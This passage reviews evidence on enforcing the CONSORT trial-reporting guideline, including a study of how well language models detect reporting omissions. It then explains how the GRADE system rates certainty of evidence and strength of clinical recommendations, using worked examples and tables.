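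None of these trends can isolate the effect of CONSORT. Over the same years, journals introduced registration, reviewers began to rate risk of bias systematically, and trials came to involve more authors and institutions.

### Randomised experiments on enforcement

Several teams have tested ways to enforce CONSORT in experiments that randomly assigned manuscripts or authors to groups. Manuscripts in both groups go through the same journals in the same years, so differences between journals and the general improvement in reporting cannot explain the result. A randomised experiment on a few hundred manuscripts is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of thousands of trials in different journals. However, these experiments measured only what an extra step added, because most of the journals already supported CONSORT and nobody randomised endorsement itself.

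The easiest step for a journal is to ask peer reviewers to check for CONSORT items. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, randomising 510 trial reports at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. For half of the reports, reviewers received an email that listed ten important and often neglected items and asked them to request any that were missing. In the 243 manuscripts that were later published, authors had adequately reported 69.3% of the items in the reminder group and 66.6% in the control group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.6 percentage points worse to 8.0 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one. A parallel experiment with trial protocols had a similar result, with 46.1% of items adequately reported in the reminder group and 45.6%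 in the control group.

Giving authors a better checklist did not clearly help either. A trial with several unusual features can need items from two or three CONSORT extensions, so Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues built a website that combined them into one list (*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, 2016). They tested it at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. While revising their manuscripts, authors had either the full tool or, in the control group, only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. The revised reports contained 51% of the selected items with the full tool and 47% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 points worse to 10 points better.

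The WebCONSORT experiment also found that journals and authors often misjudged which checklist applied to a manuscript, which limits how much a checklist can help. The team had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials, although journals had sent the authors to a website for such reports. For almost a quarter of the rest, the authors chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed.

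Perhaps the revision stage is too late to improve reporting. In a pilot study at *BMJ Open*, only five of 20 authors added anything to their methods section after completing a checklist at submission. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) tested COBWEB, a tool that shows authors CONSORT's requirements as they write. Students used it to draft six sections of a report from a published protocol, and their drafts were more complete than those written without it. However, the students worked in a controlled writing session and did not have to reconstruct what had happened in a trial of their own.

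Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried something similar under ordinary conditions. They gave authors writing up several kinds of health study a document template with the relevant guideline built in, and only recommended the guideline to a control group. Only 37 of the 130 authors sent back a finished manuscript. The template group reported 57% of items completely and the control group 50%, but the interval for the difference ran from about 5 points worse to 18 points better with the template. With so few manuscripts, the experiment could not show whether the template worked.

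Adding a reviewer with the right expertise has produced better results. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested the effects of adding a statistical reviewer and of suggesting that clinical reviewers use checklists such as CONSORT at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. A systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combines the result for statistical reviewers with that of another experiment at the same journal, for a total of 105 manuscripts. Adding a statistical reviewer raised the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (interval 0.19 to 0.98). Suggesting a checklist had no clear effect. The editors of *PLOS Medicine* cite another randomised trial, published in *The BMJ*, in which an extra review only for missing guideline items improved manuscripts.

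Blanco and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether checking manuscripts improves reporting, at *BMJ Open*. One researcher, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well, checked each manuscript in the intervention group against eight core items. He listed specific requests, such as naming the people who were blinded instead of calling the trial "double blind", and the editor sent the list to the authors with the usual reviews. The revised manuscripts adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 in the control group. After adjustment for the manuscripts' initial completeness, the difference was 1.43 items, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.58. All the authors in both groups had submitted a completed checklist, as required, so the gain was in addition to any effect of that requirement.

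This is encouraging, but the experiment had only 24 manuscripts, one journal and one checker. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts after review, so the team had to assign these a score. The team used eight minus the manuscript's original score, on the grounds that rejecting a badly reported trial is a kind of success. That choice is debatable, although the rejections were split evenly between the groups. Checking eight items took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which may be more than many journals have time for.

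The successful experiments differ from the others in who had to find the omissions. Speich and colleagues left this to reviewers who already had a paper to evaluate, and WebCONSORT left it to the authors. In the experiment at *BMJ Open*, an expert found the omissions and the authors only had to correct them, when they wanted the editor to accept their paper. This probably made the difference, but no experiment has compared the approaches directly.

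### Inaccurate checklists and switched outcomes

A completed checklist can be wrong. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, randomly selected 12 trials from three journals that require a checklist and publish it with the paper. Six needed a CONSORT extension, but none of their authors had used it. Of the other six papers, only one fully matched its checklist on the six core items the team compared. In another, the authors had ticked the item on allocation concealment, but the paper said only that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant. A reader could not tell from this whether anyone could have foreseen the next assignment.

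The sample is tiny, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. Still, all these papers came from journals with the strictest common policy. Editors and reviewers may have taken a checklist as a sign that the report was complete, which would make the requirement slightly harmful in some cases.

A checklist is even less likely to reveal switched outcomes, which show up only when someone compares the paper with the register or the protocol. Researchers in the COMPare project made this comparison for newly published trials and found that outcome switching persisted in leading journals that endorsed CONSORT.

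Ordinary peer review does not reliably detect inadequate reporting. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study of 119 trial manuscripts from journals including *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open*. Two experienced systematic reviewers assessed each manuscript on eight CONSORT items and on whether the primary outcome had been switched. Judged against their assessments, the usual peer review classified 5.03 of these nine points correctly on average. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had taken an online course and used a CONSORT-based tool called COBPeer, classified 6.39 correctly.

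This is a better result for a structured tool than the email reminders produced. But the novices had only this one task, while the usual reviewers also had to judge whether the research was any good. The study measured how well people detected problems and did not test whether the published papers improved as a result.

### Checking by language model

If a careful human check takes an hour and a half, software that could do it in seconds would save much of that time. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 150 trials published between 2020 and 2025. Two methodologists judged each report against the 37 parts of the 2010 checklist, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated about 70% of the items compliant, 15% non-compliant, and the rest not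 applicable to the trial. The models then read the same reports and listed the items they considered non-compliant or not applicable.

The team scored each category with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of a model's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that flagged 100 omissions, of which 40 were real, and missed another 60 real ones would have a precision and recall of 0.4 each, and so an F1 of 0.4. The best score in the test for finding non-compliant items was slightly below this, at 0.385. For compliant items, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.887, but that is less impressive than it looks. A program that labelled every item compliant without reading anything would have scored about 0.82, simply because most items were. (The paper also gives the same model an average of 0.634 over the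 three categories, which is higher than its category scores could produce, so the separate scores are a safer guide.)

Many of the errors arose when a report did not mention any changes to the trial's methods. The models tended to mark the item "not applicable", whereas the experts counted it as an omission, reasonably, because a reader cannot tell whether there were no changes or the report left them out. The models' answer is understandable, though, and a prompt that stated the rule might have prevented some of these errors. A more serious mistake was to accept a description of the random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment. A journal that relied on such a model would have missed the reports that an editor most needs to query.

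The test probably understates what language models can do now. He and colleagues gave each model one prompt with no worked examples and left out figures and tables, including the flow diagram that CONSORT asks for. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra and others of its generation. The experts' ratings are less likely to become outdated so quickly. The experts judged that 62% of the reports of these recent trials did not adequately describe how the investigators had concealed the allocation.

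## How GRADE rates the certainty of evidence

Many doctors used to prescribe hormones to women after the menopause partly to protect their hearts. They relied on observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happen to have had a treatment with people who have not. Women who took hormones had less heart disease in these studies, but the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial in the United States, then found no such protection. The results probably differed partly because women who chose hormones were already healthier and better off than women who did not, and better reporting would not have removed that difference.

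*GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) gives hormone therapy as an example of the misguided advice that can follow when guideline panels fail to consider the quality of their evidence. Panels already had plenty of systems for grading evidence, but the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) says that many were out of date and that they did not separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. The GRADE Working Group began developing a common system in 2000.

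### From a question to a rating

GRADE users begin with a question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes, such as "In people over 65 with atrial fibrillation, does this drug prevent more strokes than aspirin?" Reviewers use these details to decide which studies to look for and how well each one fits, so a question like "Do blood thinners work?" is too vague.

The outcomes should be things patients care about, such as strokes, and not only laboratory measurements. A guideline panel scores each outcome's importance from 1 to 9. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), classes outcomes that score 7 or more as critical, and only these determine the overall rating of the evidence behind a recommendation.

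Reviewers then collect the relevant studies, estimate the effect on each outcome, and rate the certainty of each estimate separately. The same trials can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. Investigators can usually find out whether a patient who left a trial has died, for example, but not how she would have filled in a questionnaire about her quality of life. If a panel needs one rating for everything, it usually takes the lowest among the critical outcomes, as Siemieniuk and Guyatt explain in *What is GRADE?*

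GRADE rates certainty at four levels. The wording in the last column of the table follows *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a series in *The BMJ* that restates the essentials of the method.

| Certainty | What it means | How to state a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The drug reduces strokes |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | The drug likely reduces strokes |
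| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The drug may reduce strokes |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | We are very uncertain whether the drug reduces strokes |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Researchers can adjust an observational comparison for differences they measured, such as age or smoking, but not for differences they didn't measure. The observational evidence on hormones and heart disease would have started at low, so a panel could have said only that hormones "may" protect the heart, unless it had found a reason to raise the rating.

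Some harms are an exception because they hardly ever happen without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were in hospital with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Guyatt and colleagues accept such a study as high-certainty evidence, even without a comparison group, because very few people would have had these problems in a given month without the procedure.

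### Reasons to rate down

Reviewers consider five possible problems: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. They can lower the rating by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one, but never below "very low".

**Risk of bias.** One badly run trial does not necessarily lower the rating, because it may contribute little to the combined estimate. Reviewers following *Core GRADE 4* class each study as having a low or high risk of bias and check how much weight each class carries in the combined estimate. If the high-risk studies carry more than roughly 55% or 65% of the weight, reviewers normally rate the evidence down. If the low-risk studies carry a substantial share of the weight, reviewers compare the two sets of results. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays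 by an average of 1.0 day, while six high-risk trials found an average of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate the evidence down.

When the low-risk and high-risk studies agree, reviewers can use them all without rating down, because the flaws do not seem to have distorted the results. This is sensible if there are plenty of data. It is less convincing in one example in *Core GRADE 4*, a review of whether colostrum helps premature babies reach full feeding sooner. The low-risk trials found that it did so by 4.2 days and the high-risk trials by 3.5 days, but both confidence intervals ran from about nine days sooner to one or two days later, so a substantial bias could have gone unnoticed.

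Reviewers also consider which way a bias would push the result. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, patients who took the drug did not report more side effects than patients who didn't take it. Doctors who knew that a patient was taking an extra drug would, if anything, have blamed it for more symptoms. The lack of blinding therefore could not easily explain the result, so the reviewers did not rate down the certainty of the evidence.

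**Inconsistency** means unexplained differences between the results of studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which two studies find that a treatment more than halves the risk, and two others find that it raises the risk by 17% and 25%, so the average would describe none of the four results. Reviewers look at how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on different sides of an important threshold, such as no effect.

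Differences between the patients or treatments do not count as inconsistency if the results agree. A drug that works equally well in young and old patients is easier to recommend widely. If the results disagree, reviewers test a few explanations they chose beforehand. They should also have predicted the direction of each difference. One review of HIV treatment for people with tuberculosis had predicted that starting early would do less good in patients with very weak immune systems. The results pointed the other way, though not clearly enough to rule out chance. Without the prediction, the reviewers could easily have made up a biological explanation to fit the results.

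**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the question and the studies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, randomised trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The omicron variant then replaced the earlier ones, and in laboratory tests the antibodies were much worse at neutralising it. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WHO panel came to regard the same trials as very indirect evidence, because the patients in them had been infected with earlier variants.

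The mismatch can also be in the comparison. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with an older one, haloperidol, at 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose. The newer drugs' side effects looked mild by comparison, but a doctor choosing between the drugs would want to know how they compare at normal doses.

The most common concern is surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for something patients care about. For example, six trials with 458 patients compared two procedures for a narrowed heart valve. None followed patients' symptoms over the long term, so reviewers had to infer them from the area of the valve opening. They rated the certainty as very low because of this indirectness, and because of imprecision and inconsistency. How far a surrogate lowers the rating depends on how well it predicts the real outcome. For fractures in patients with kidney failure,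 Guyatt and colleagues suggest lowering the certainty by one level if the trials measured bone density, but by two if they measured only calcium and phosphate metabolism.

Indirect evidence is sometimes the best available. Patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve can have a mechanical one, which requires long-term blood thinners, or one made from animal tissue, which does not. Observational studies that compared the valves directly provided only very low-certainty evidence about bleeding. Reviewers therefore used five randomised trials in other patients, which found about three times as much bleeding with the blood thinner warfarin as with placebo. They lowered the rating of this evidence by one level for indirectness, to moderate certainty.

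**Imprecision** is uncertainty from limited data. Reviewers lower the certainty rating when the confidence interval includes effects that would change their conclusion, usually by two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of corticosteroids was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than the standard dose. But the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so the lower dose could be much better or much worse.

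A small trial can also produce a large effect by luck, with a confidence interval that rules out zero effect. If the relative risk reduction exceeds about 30% or 40%, reviewers should check whether the studies together have enough patients. The usual standard is the number that a single trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a modest relative reduction of 20% or 25%, at the 5% significance threshold. For an outcome that affects 20% of untreated patients, detecting a 25% reduction takes about 900 patients in each group, so an early trial with 60 in each group would be far too small.

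**Publication bias** arises when researchers or companies do not publish studies with disappointing results. *Core GRADE 4* cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and three others.

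Reviewers can seldom check a regulator's files like this, so they look for indirect signs. A funnel plot shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and if the unfavourable side is empty, some studies may be missing. But small studies can also be more biased than large ones, which would produce the same pattern. Another sign is a set of small, commercially funded studies, such as the 11 trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, the largest of which had 234 participants. Because nobody can prove that no unpublished studies exist, reviewers describe publication bias as either "strongly suspected" or "undetected".

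### Rating observational evidence up

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if it has no serious problems of the kinds above. The usual reason is a large effect. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can justify raising the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can justify two, because an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be very strong to produce such an effect by itself. In a review of sudden infant death, the odds of death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (interval 2.98 to 6.68). This would raise the certainty from low to moderate.

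A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, is another reason to rate certainty up. But a gradient can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The third reason applies when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still do better than the rest. The difference in sickness cannot explain the result, and the drug probably works even better than it appears.

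When reviewers assess observational studies with ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions), the evidence starts at high certainty instead of low. They use the tool to rate confounding and each other source of bias as low, moderate, serious or critical, so starting at low certainty would penalise the same confounding twice. Reviewers then usually lower the rating by two levels for confounding. Schünemann, Cuello and colleagues (2019) provide the guidance on using ROBINS-I within GRADE.

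Guyatt and colleagues say the final rating should be the same by either route. An advantage of ROBINS-I is that reviewers have to say what the confounding is instead of assuming it from the type of study. But the tool is hard to use, and research on its first version found that teams often applied it incorrectly.

### A worked example

In this invented example, four randomised trials with 1,480 patients compared a drug with a placebo in people at high risk of stroke. Without the drug, 200 in 1,000 patients have a stroke. The combined relative risk from the trials is 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.94).

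Reviewers convert this into absolute numbers by multiplying the relative risk by the baseline risk, which is the risk without the drug:

- best estimate: 200 × 0.75 = 150 strokes per 1,000, or 50 fewer
- most favourable end of the interval: 200 × 0.60 = 120, or 80 fewer
- least favourable end: 200 × 0.94 = 188, or 12 fewer

*Core GRADE 6* explains that the baseline risk should come from studies of people like those who will receive the treatment, who may be at higher or lower risk than the trial patients.

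The reviewers have decided that preventing fewer than 20 strokes per 1,000 would not justify the burden of taking the drug. GRADE users call this threshold the minimal important difference, and it should reflect what patients value. The best estimate of 50 is well above the threshold, so the reviewers rate their certainty that the drug has an important benefit. But the interval extends below the threshold, to 12, so they lower the rating one level for imprecision. They have no other concerns, so the final rating is moderate certainty.

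They then enter the result in a summary of findings table. Cochrane allows up to seven rows in these tables, one for each important outcome. The row for strokes might look like this:

| Outcome | Trials (patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Difference (95% interval) | Certainty | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 4 (1,480) | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) | 200 per 1,000 | 150 per 1,000 | 50 fewer per 1,000 (80 fewer to 12 fewer) | Moderate, because of imprecision | The drug likely has an important benefit in preventing strokes |

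Other rows would cover outcomes such as serious bleeding and death, each with its own rating. A reader can see from one row how large the benefit is, how certain the reviewers are, and why they are not more certain.

### Different claims, different ratings

The "moderate" in the table is not a rating of the trials or of the drug. It is a rating of one claim, that the drug prevents at least 20 strokes per 1,000 in patients like these. The same relative risk and interval support other claims with more certainty:

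| Risk without the drug | Claim | Strokes prevented per 1,000 (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 200 per 1,000 | The drug prevents some strokes | 50 (12 to 80) | High |
| 200 per 1,000 | It prevents at least 10 per 1,000 | 50 (12 to 80) | High |
| 200 per 1,000 | It prevents at least 20 per 1,000 | 50 (12 to 80) | Moderate |
| 20 per 1,000 | It prevents fewer than 20 per 1,000 | 5 (1 to 8) | High |

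The last row is for people at much lower risk, assuming the drug has the same relative effect on them. The whole interval is below the line, so the reviewers can be highly certain that the benefit is too small to matter.

GRADE's original definition of certainty, confidence that "the estimates of the effect are correct", obscured this because it sounds like confidence in the figure of 50. Few people would be confident that the effect is exactly 50, and a patient who would take the drug for any benefit above 20 does not care whether the true figure is 45 or 60. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) therefore redefined certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range.

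The threshold can depend on who is deciding. Hultcrantz and colleagues give the example of ticagrelor, a drug that may prevent one death a year among 100 typical patients who have had a heart attack. A rich country might pay for it even if the benefit were somewhat smaller, so it could be highly certain that the benefit is large enough. In a poor country, the same money might save many more lives elsewhere, so the health ministry might want a reduction of ten deaths per 100 and could be highly certain that ticagrelor falls short of that.

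A small change in the threshold can change a rating. In the review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers set the threshold for an important benefit at 5 fewer deaths per 1,000, Guyatt and colleagues would not rate down for imprecision, but at a threshold of 10 they would rate down one level. Reviewers should choose the threshold before seeing the interval, and state it, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the rating they prefer. According to *GRADE guidance 36*, the rating for inconsistency can also depend on the claim, since studies may all show a benefit but differ on whether it is important.

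Reviewers who do not want to decide what counts as important can set the threshold at zero effect. But if the best estimate is close to zero, the natural claim is that the treatment makes little or no difference, and reviewers must still decide how large an effect counts as "little".

### What Core GRADE simplified

Guyatt (2025) acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that spreading the GRADE guidance over 20 years of papers had left it poorly organised and partly out of date. The seven Core GRADE articles cover only comparisons between two options, mainly from the patient's point of view. They leave out network meta-analysis, a method for comparing many treatments at once.

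The series also reduces the number of judgements reviewers make. Earlier guidance let them rate their certainty that an effect was small, moderate or large, which required several thresholds. Core GRADE keeps only two types of threshold, no effect and the minimal important difference, because users had found the others difficult. Reviewers can still rate certainty up for large effects and dose-response gradients, but no longer for confounding that would have hidden the effect.

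Guyatt and colleagues favour simpler tools for assessing individual studies. They prefer ROBUST-RCT, a new instrument with six core items, to Cochrane's more complex RoB 2, although they admit that experience with ROBUST-RCT is limited. Observational studies start at low certainty, which makes ROBINS-I unnecessary. These choices should save review teams considerable time, but they also discard some information. A study just over the threshold for high risk of bias counts the same as one with severe flaws, and review teams set that threshold differently. Some have classed a study as high risk for one serious flaw, and others only for three.

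The guidance is less clear about how many levels a very imprecise result should lose. *GRADE Guidance 34* told reviewers to consider two or three when the interval appreciably crosses a threshold, but the flow chart in *Core GRADE 2* stops at two. Guyatt nevertheless suggests, in answers to users' questions in CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE*, that three might be right for a single trial with a handful of events.

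Another of his answers shows how much judgement the simplified method still needs. A user asked about two large, well-run trials that found a relative risk of death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. Guyatt would take off two levels for imprecision if there were no other problems, because the treatment might well increase deaths. But reviewers who had already taken off a level for another problem might take off only one for imprecision, if "low" seemed to describe the evidence more fairly than "very low". He thinks a rating is wrong if it conflicts with a well-informed overall impression. This guards against adding up deductions mechanically, but it also means that "one level for imprecision" may represent different amounts of imprecision in different reviews.

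## How GRADE separates certainty from strength of recommendation

Before GRADE, many guideline panels used a single letter both to describe their evidence and to grade their advice. In the 1990s, the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network (SIGN), which writes guidelines for Scotland's health service, used a scale that came from a US government agency:

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
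| A | At least one randomised trial, within a body of research of good overall quality and consistency |
| B | Well-conducted clinical studies, but no randomised trials |
| C | Expert reports, opinions or experience, without good studies that apply directly |

SIGN called these letters grades of recommendation, but each one depended on the type of study available. Schünemann and colleagues discuss two treatments for which the letters would be misleading. Long-term warfarin could earn an A, because good randomised trials found that it made another blood clot less likely in people who had had one for no obvious reason. But warfarin is inconvenient and makes bleeding more likely, and some well-informed patients would rather stop taking it. Prompt antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could get no better than a B, because nobody has run a randomised trial comparing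 them with delayed antibiotics, yet hardly anyone would refuse them. A doctor who read the letters as advice would therefore recommend warfarin more strongly than prompt antibiotics for sepsis.

GRADE panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel should make a weak recommendation for long-term warfarin even though the certainty of the evidence is high, and would very likely make a strong one for prompt antibiotics even though the certainty is low.

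### What "strong" and "weak" mean

A panel recommends for or against a treatment, compared with some alternative, and calls the recommendation strong or weak. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, define strength as how confident the panel can be that the desirable consequences outweigh the undesirable ones. They also explain what each label means in practice:

| | Strong recommendation | Weak recommendation |
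|---|---|---|
| Patients | All or almost all informed people would choose the treatment | Most would choose it, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinicians | Can spend less time on the decision and more on helping patients follow it | Should help each patient find the choice that fits her values, perhaps with a decision aid |
| Policymakers | Can adopt it as policy in most situations, and may judge the quality of care by it | Need substantial debate first, and should not judge care by how many patients get the treatment |

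Alhazzani and Guyatt (2018), in *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future*, sum up a strong recommendation as "just do it" and a weak one as "it depends". Folate supplements before and during pregnancy warrant a strong recommendation because high-certainty evidence shows that they prevent neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain or spine, and because they are cheap and have no proven adverse effects. Chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer warrants a weak recommendation because an appreciable number of women feel that a small gain in survival does not justify the side effects.

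Some panels worry that doctors will confuse a "weak" recommendation with weak evidence, or think they can ignore it, so GRADE also allows "conditional", "discretionary" or "qualified". Many panels write "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones. In a randomised trial that compared three such pairs of phrases, none was clearly better at conveying the difference, so readers probably need the definitions as well.

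A strong recommendation can still have low priority. A British guideline on hip fractures recommended a particular kind of nail for one type of fracture, but gave this recommendation low priority because most surgeons already used the nail.

### What determines the strength

The wider the gap between benefits and harms, the more likely a panel is to make a strong recommendation. Aspirin after a heart attack reduces deaths, costs little and has few side effects, so the choice is easy. In people with a new kidney, tacrolimus preserves the transplant better than cyclosporine but causes more diabetes, so a panel comparing the two drugs would probably make a weak recommendation. Both examples come from *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper on how panels should decide.

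The gap between certainty and strength of recommendation depends on how much patients care about each outcome, which GRADE users call their values and preferences. Chemotherapy may cause severe side effects and extend survival only slightly, yet most patients may still want it. Ideally, a panel looks for studies of patients' preferences and states its assumptions in numbers. One American panel on blood thinners assumed that a typical patient would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious bleeds in the gut. That ratio fits a study in which researchers asked patients how many such bleeds they would tolerate to prevent eight strokes in every 100 people. Most would accept 22, but a few would accept only a small risk of bleeding. A panel is more likely to make a weak recommendation when patients differ this much or when it does not know what they want.

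Panels with different values can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Two panels within one guideline project used the same trial to choose between aspirin and clopidogrel, a more expensive drug. The stroke panel preferred clopidogrel because it highly valued a small reduction in strokes. The panel on diseased leg arteries preferred aspirin because it highly valued avoiding large costs for small benefits. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, since each panel declared its values. The conflicting recommendations might not help a patient with both conditions, but her doctor could see what the panels disagreed about.

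Cost, which varies by country, also affects the strength of a recommendation. According to Andrews and colleagues, a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as the salary of one nurse in the United States, four in Poland or 20 in China.

GRADE's Evidence to Decision framework brings these considerations together on a form, where the panel records a judgement on each criterion and the evidence for it. Besides benefits, harms, certainty, values and cost, the panel can consider equity (whether the advice would widen or narrow gaps between groups), acceptability to the people affected, and feasibility. The Japanese Society of Intensive Care Medicine (JSICM) has a form on the choice between dopamine and adrenaline, with a fixed set of answers for each criterion. The panel can rate the desirable effects as trivial, small, moderate or large, or answer "varies" or "don't know".

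The extra criteria can change the advice. A Canadian panel on immigrant and refugee health advised against routinely screening women for partner violence, partly because their families were vulnerable to disruption and possible deportation. A panel that looked only at clinical outcomes might have missed that risk.

*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) divides the criteria into primary ones (benefits and harms, certainty, and values) and secondary ones (cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity), which matter most when a panel is advising on a whole population. There is no formula for combining them, so two panels could fill in the form identically and still disagree about the strength of the recommendation.

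### All four combinations

Because strength depends on so much besides certainty, every combination of the two ratings is possible:

| Certainty | Strength | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Folate before and during pregnancy | It prevents severe birth defects, with no proven harm |
| High | Weak | Chemotherapy added to radiotherapy for inoperable, locally advanced lung cancer | Patients gain a few months on average but suffer more side effects |
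| Low | Weak | Compression stockings on long flights | The trials found a large reduction in blood clots but were seriously flawed |
| Very low | Strong | The antiviral drug oseltamivir for patients in hospital with H5N1 bird flu | The disease is often fatal, and the drug may help |

People are often most puzzled when high certainty comes with a weak recommendation. Suppose larger trials of our invented drug, which prevents 50 strokes per 1,000 high-risk patients, have narrowed the interval to between 40 and 60. They have also shown, with high certainty, that the drug causes 30 more major bleeds per 1,000. For a typical patient, the burden of taking the drug is as bad as 20 strokes per 1,000, so the reviewers set their threshold there.

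Each patient can convert the drug's disadvantages into an equivalent number of strokes per 1,000 and compare the total with the 50 strokes it prevents. If she considers a stroke three times as bad as a major bleed, for example, the 30 bleeds count as 10 strokes.

| Patient's view | Burden | Bleeds | Total disadvantage | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A stroke is three times as bad as a bleed | 20 | 10 | 30 | Takes the drug |
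| A bleed is as bad as a stroke | 20 | 30 | 50 | Could go either way |
| A stroke is three times as bad as a bleed, but regular treatment is a great nuisance | 45 | 10 | 55 | Declines |

All three patients accept the same figures, so further trials would not make them agree. If most people resemble the first patient but a substantial number resemble the others, the panel should make a weak recommendation for the drug. If the drug caused 3 more bleeds per 1,000 instead of 30, the totals would be 21, 23 and 46, and all three patients would take it. The panel could then make a strong recommendation, even though the evidence would be no more certain.

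### Why low certainty usually means a weak recommendation

Certainty and strength are separate judgements, but certainty is one of the things that determine strength. Before the larger trials, it was possible that the drug prevented as few as 12 strokes per 1,000. At that figure, even the first patient in the table would be worse off taking it, because her total disadvantage is 30. The panel could not have been confident that the benefits outweighed the harms for her, let alone for almost everyone.

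*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* points out that a panel unsure how large the benefits and harms are will rarely be sure which is larger. Guyatt therefore reserves strong recommendations for high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. In a GRADE concept article that is not official guidance, Alper proposes that panels rate their certainty about the net benefit directly. A panel might then require high certainty of a net benefit to recommend strongly for a treatment, but only moderate certainty of a net harm to recommend strongly against one.

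Panels in the 1990s erred on hormone therapy by skipping this step. They had observational studies suggesting a benefit for the heart and equally uncertain evidence of a higher risk of breast cancer, which randomised trials later confirmed. Yet doctors read the panels' recommendations as strong, and many family doctors enthusiastically encouraged women to take hormones. Andrews and colleagues argue that a weak recommendation for hormones, or perhaps even against them, would have been right at the time. Cautious women could then have declined, and less cautious women could have chosen hormones knowing that the benefit was uncertain.

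### When low certainty can justify strong advice

Andrews and colleagues accept five situations in which a panel may recommend strongly on low or very low certainty:

| Situation | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A possible benefit when life is at risk | Bleeding in the brain in a patient on warfarin | Give plasma or vitamin K to reverse the drug |
| An uncertain benefit with known harm or very high cost | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Do not screen |
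| Two options that seem equally effective, one of which is known to be less harmful | Early stomach lymphoma with *Helicobacter pylori* infection | Treat the infection first, instead of using radiotherapy or surgery |
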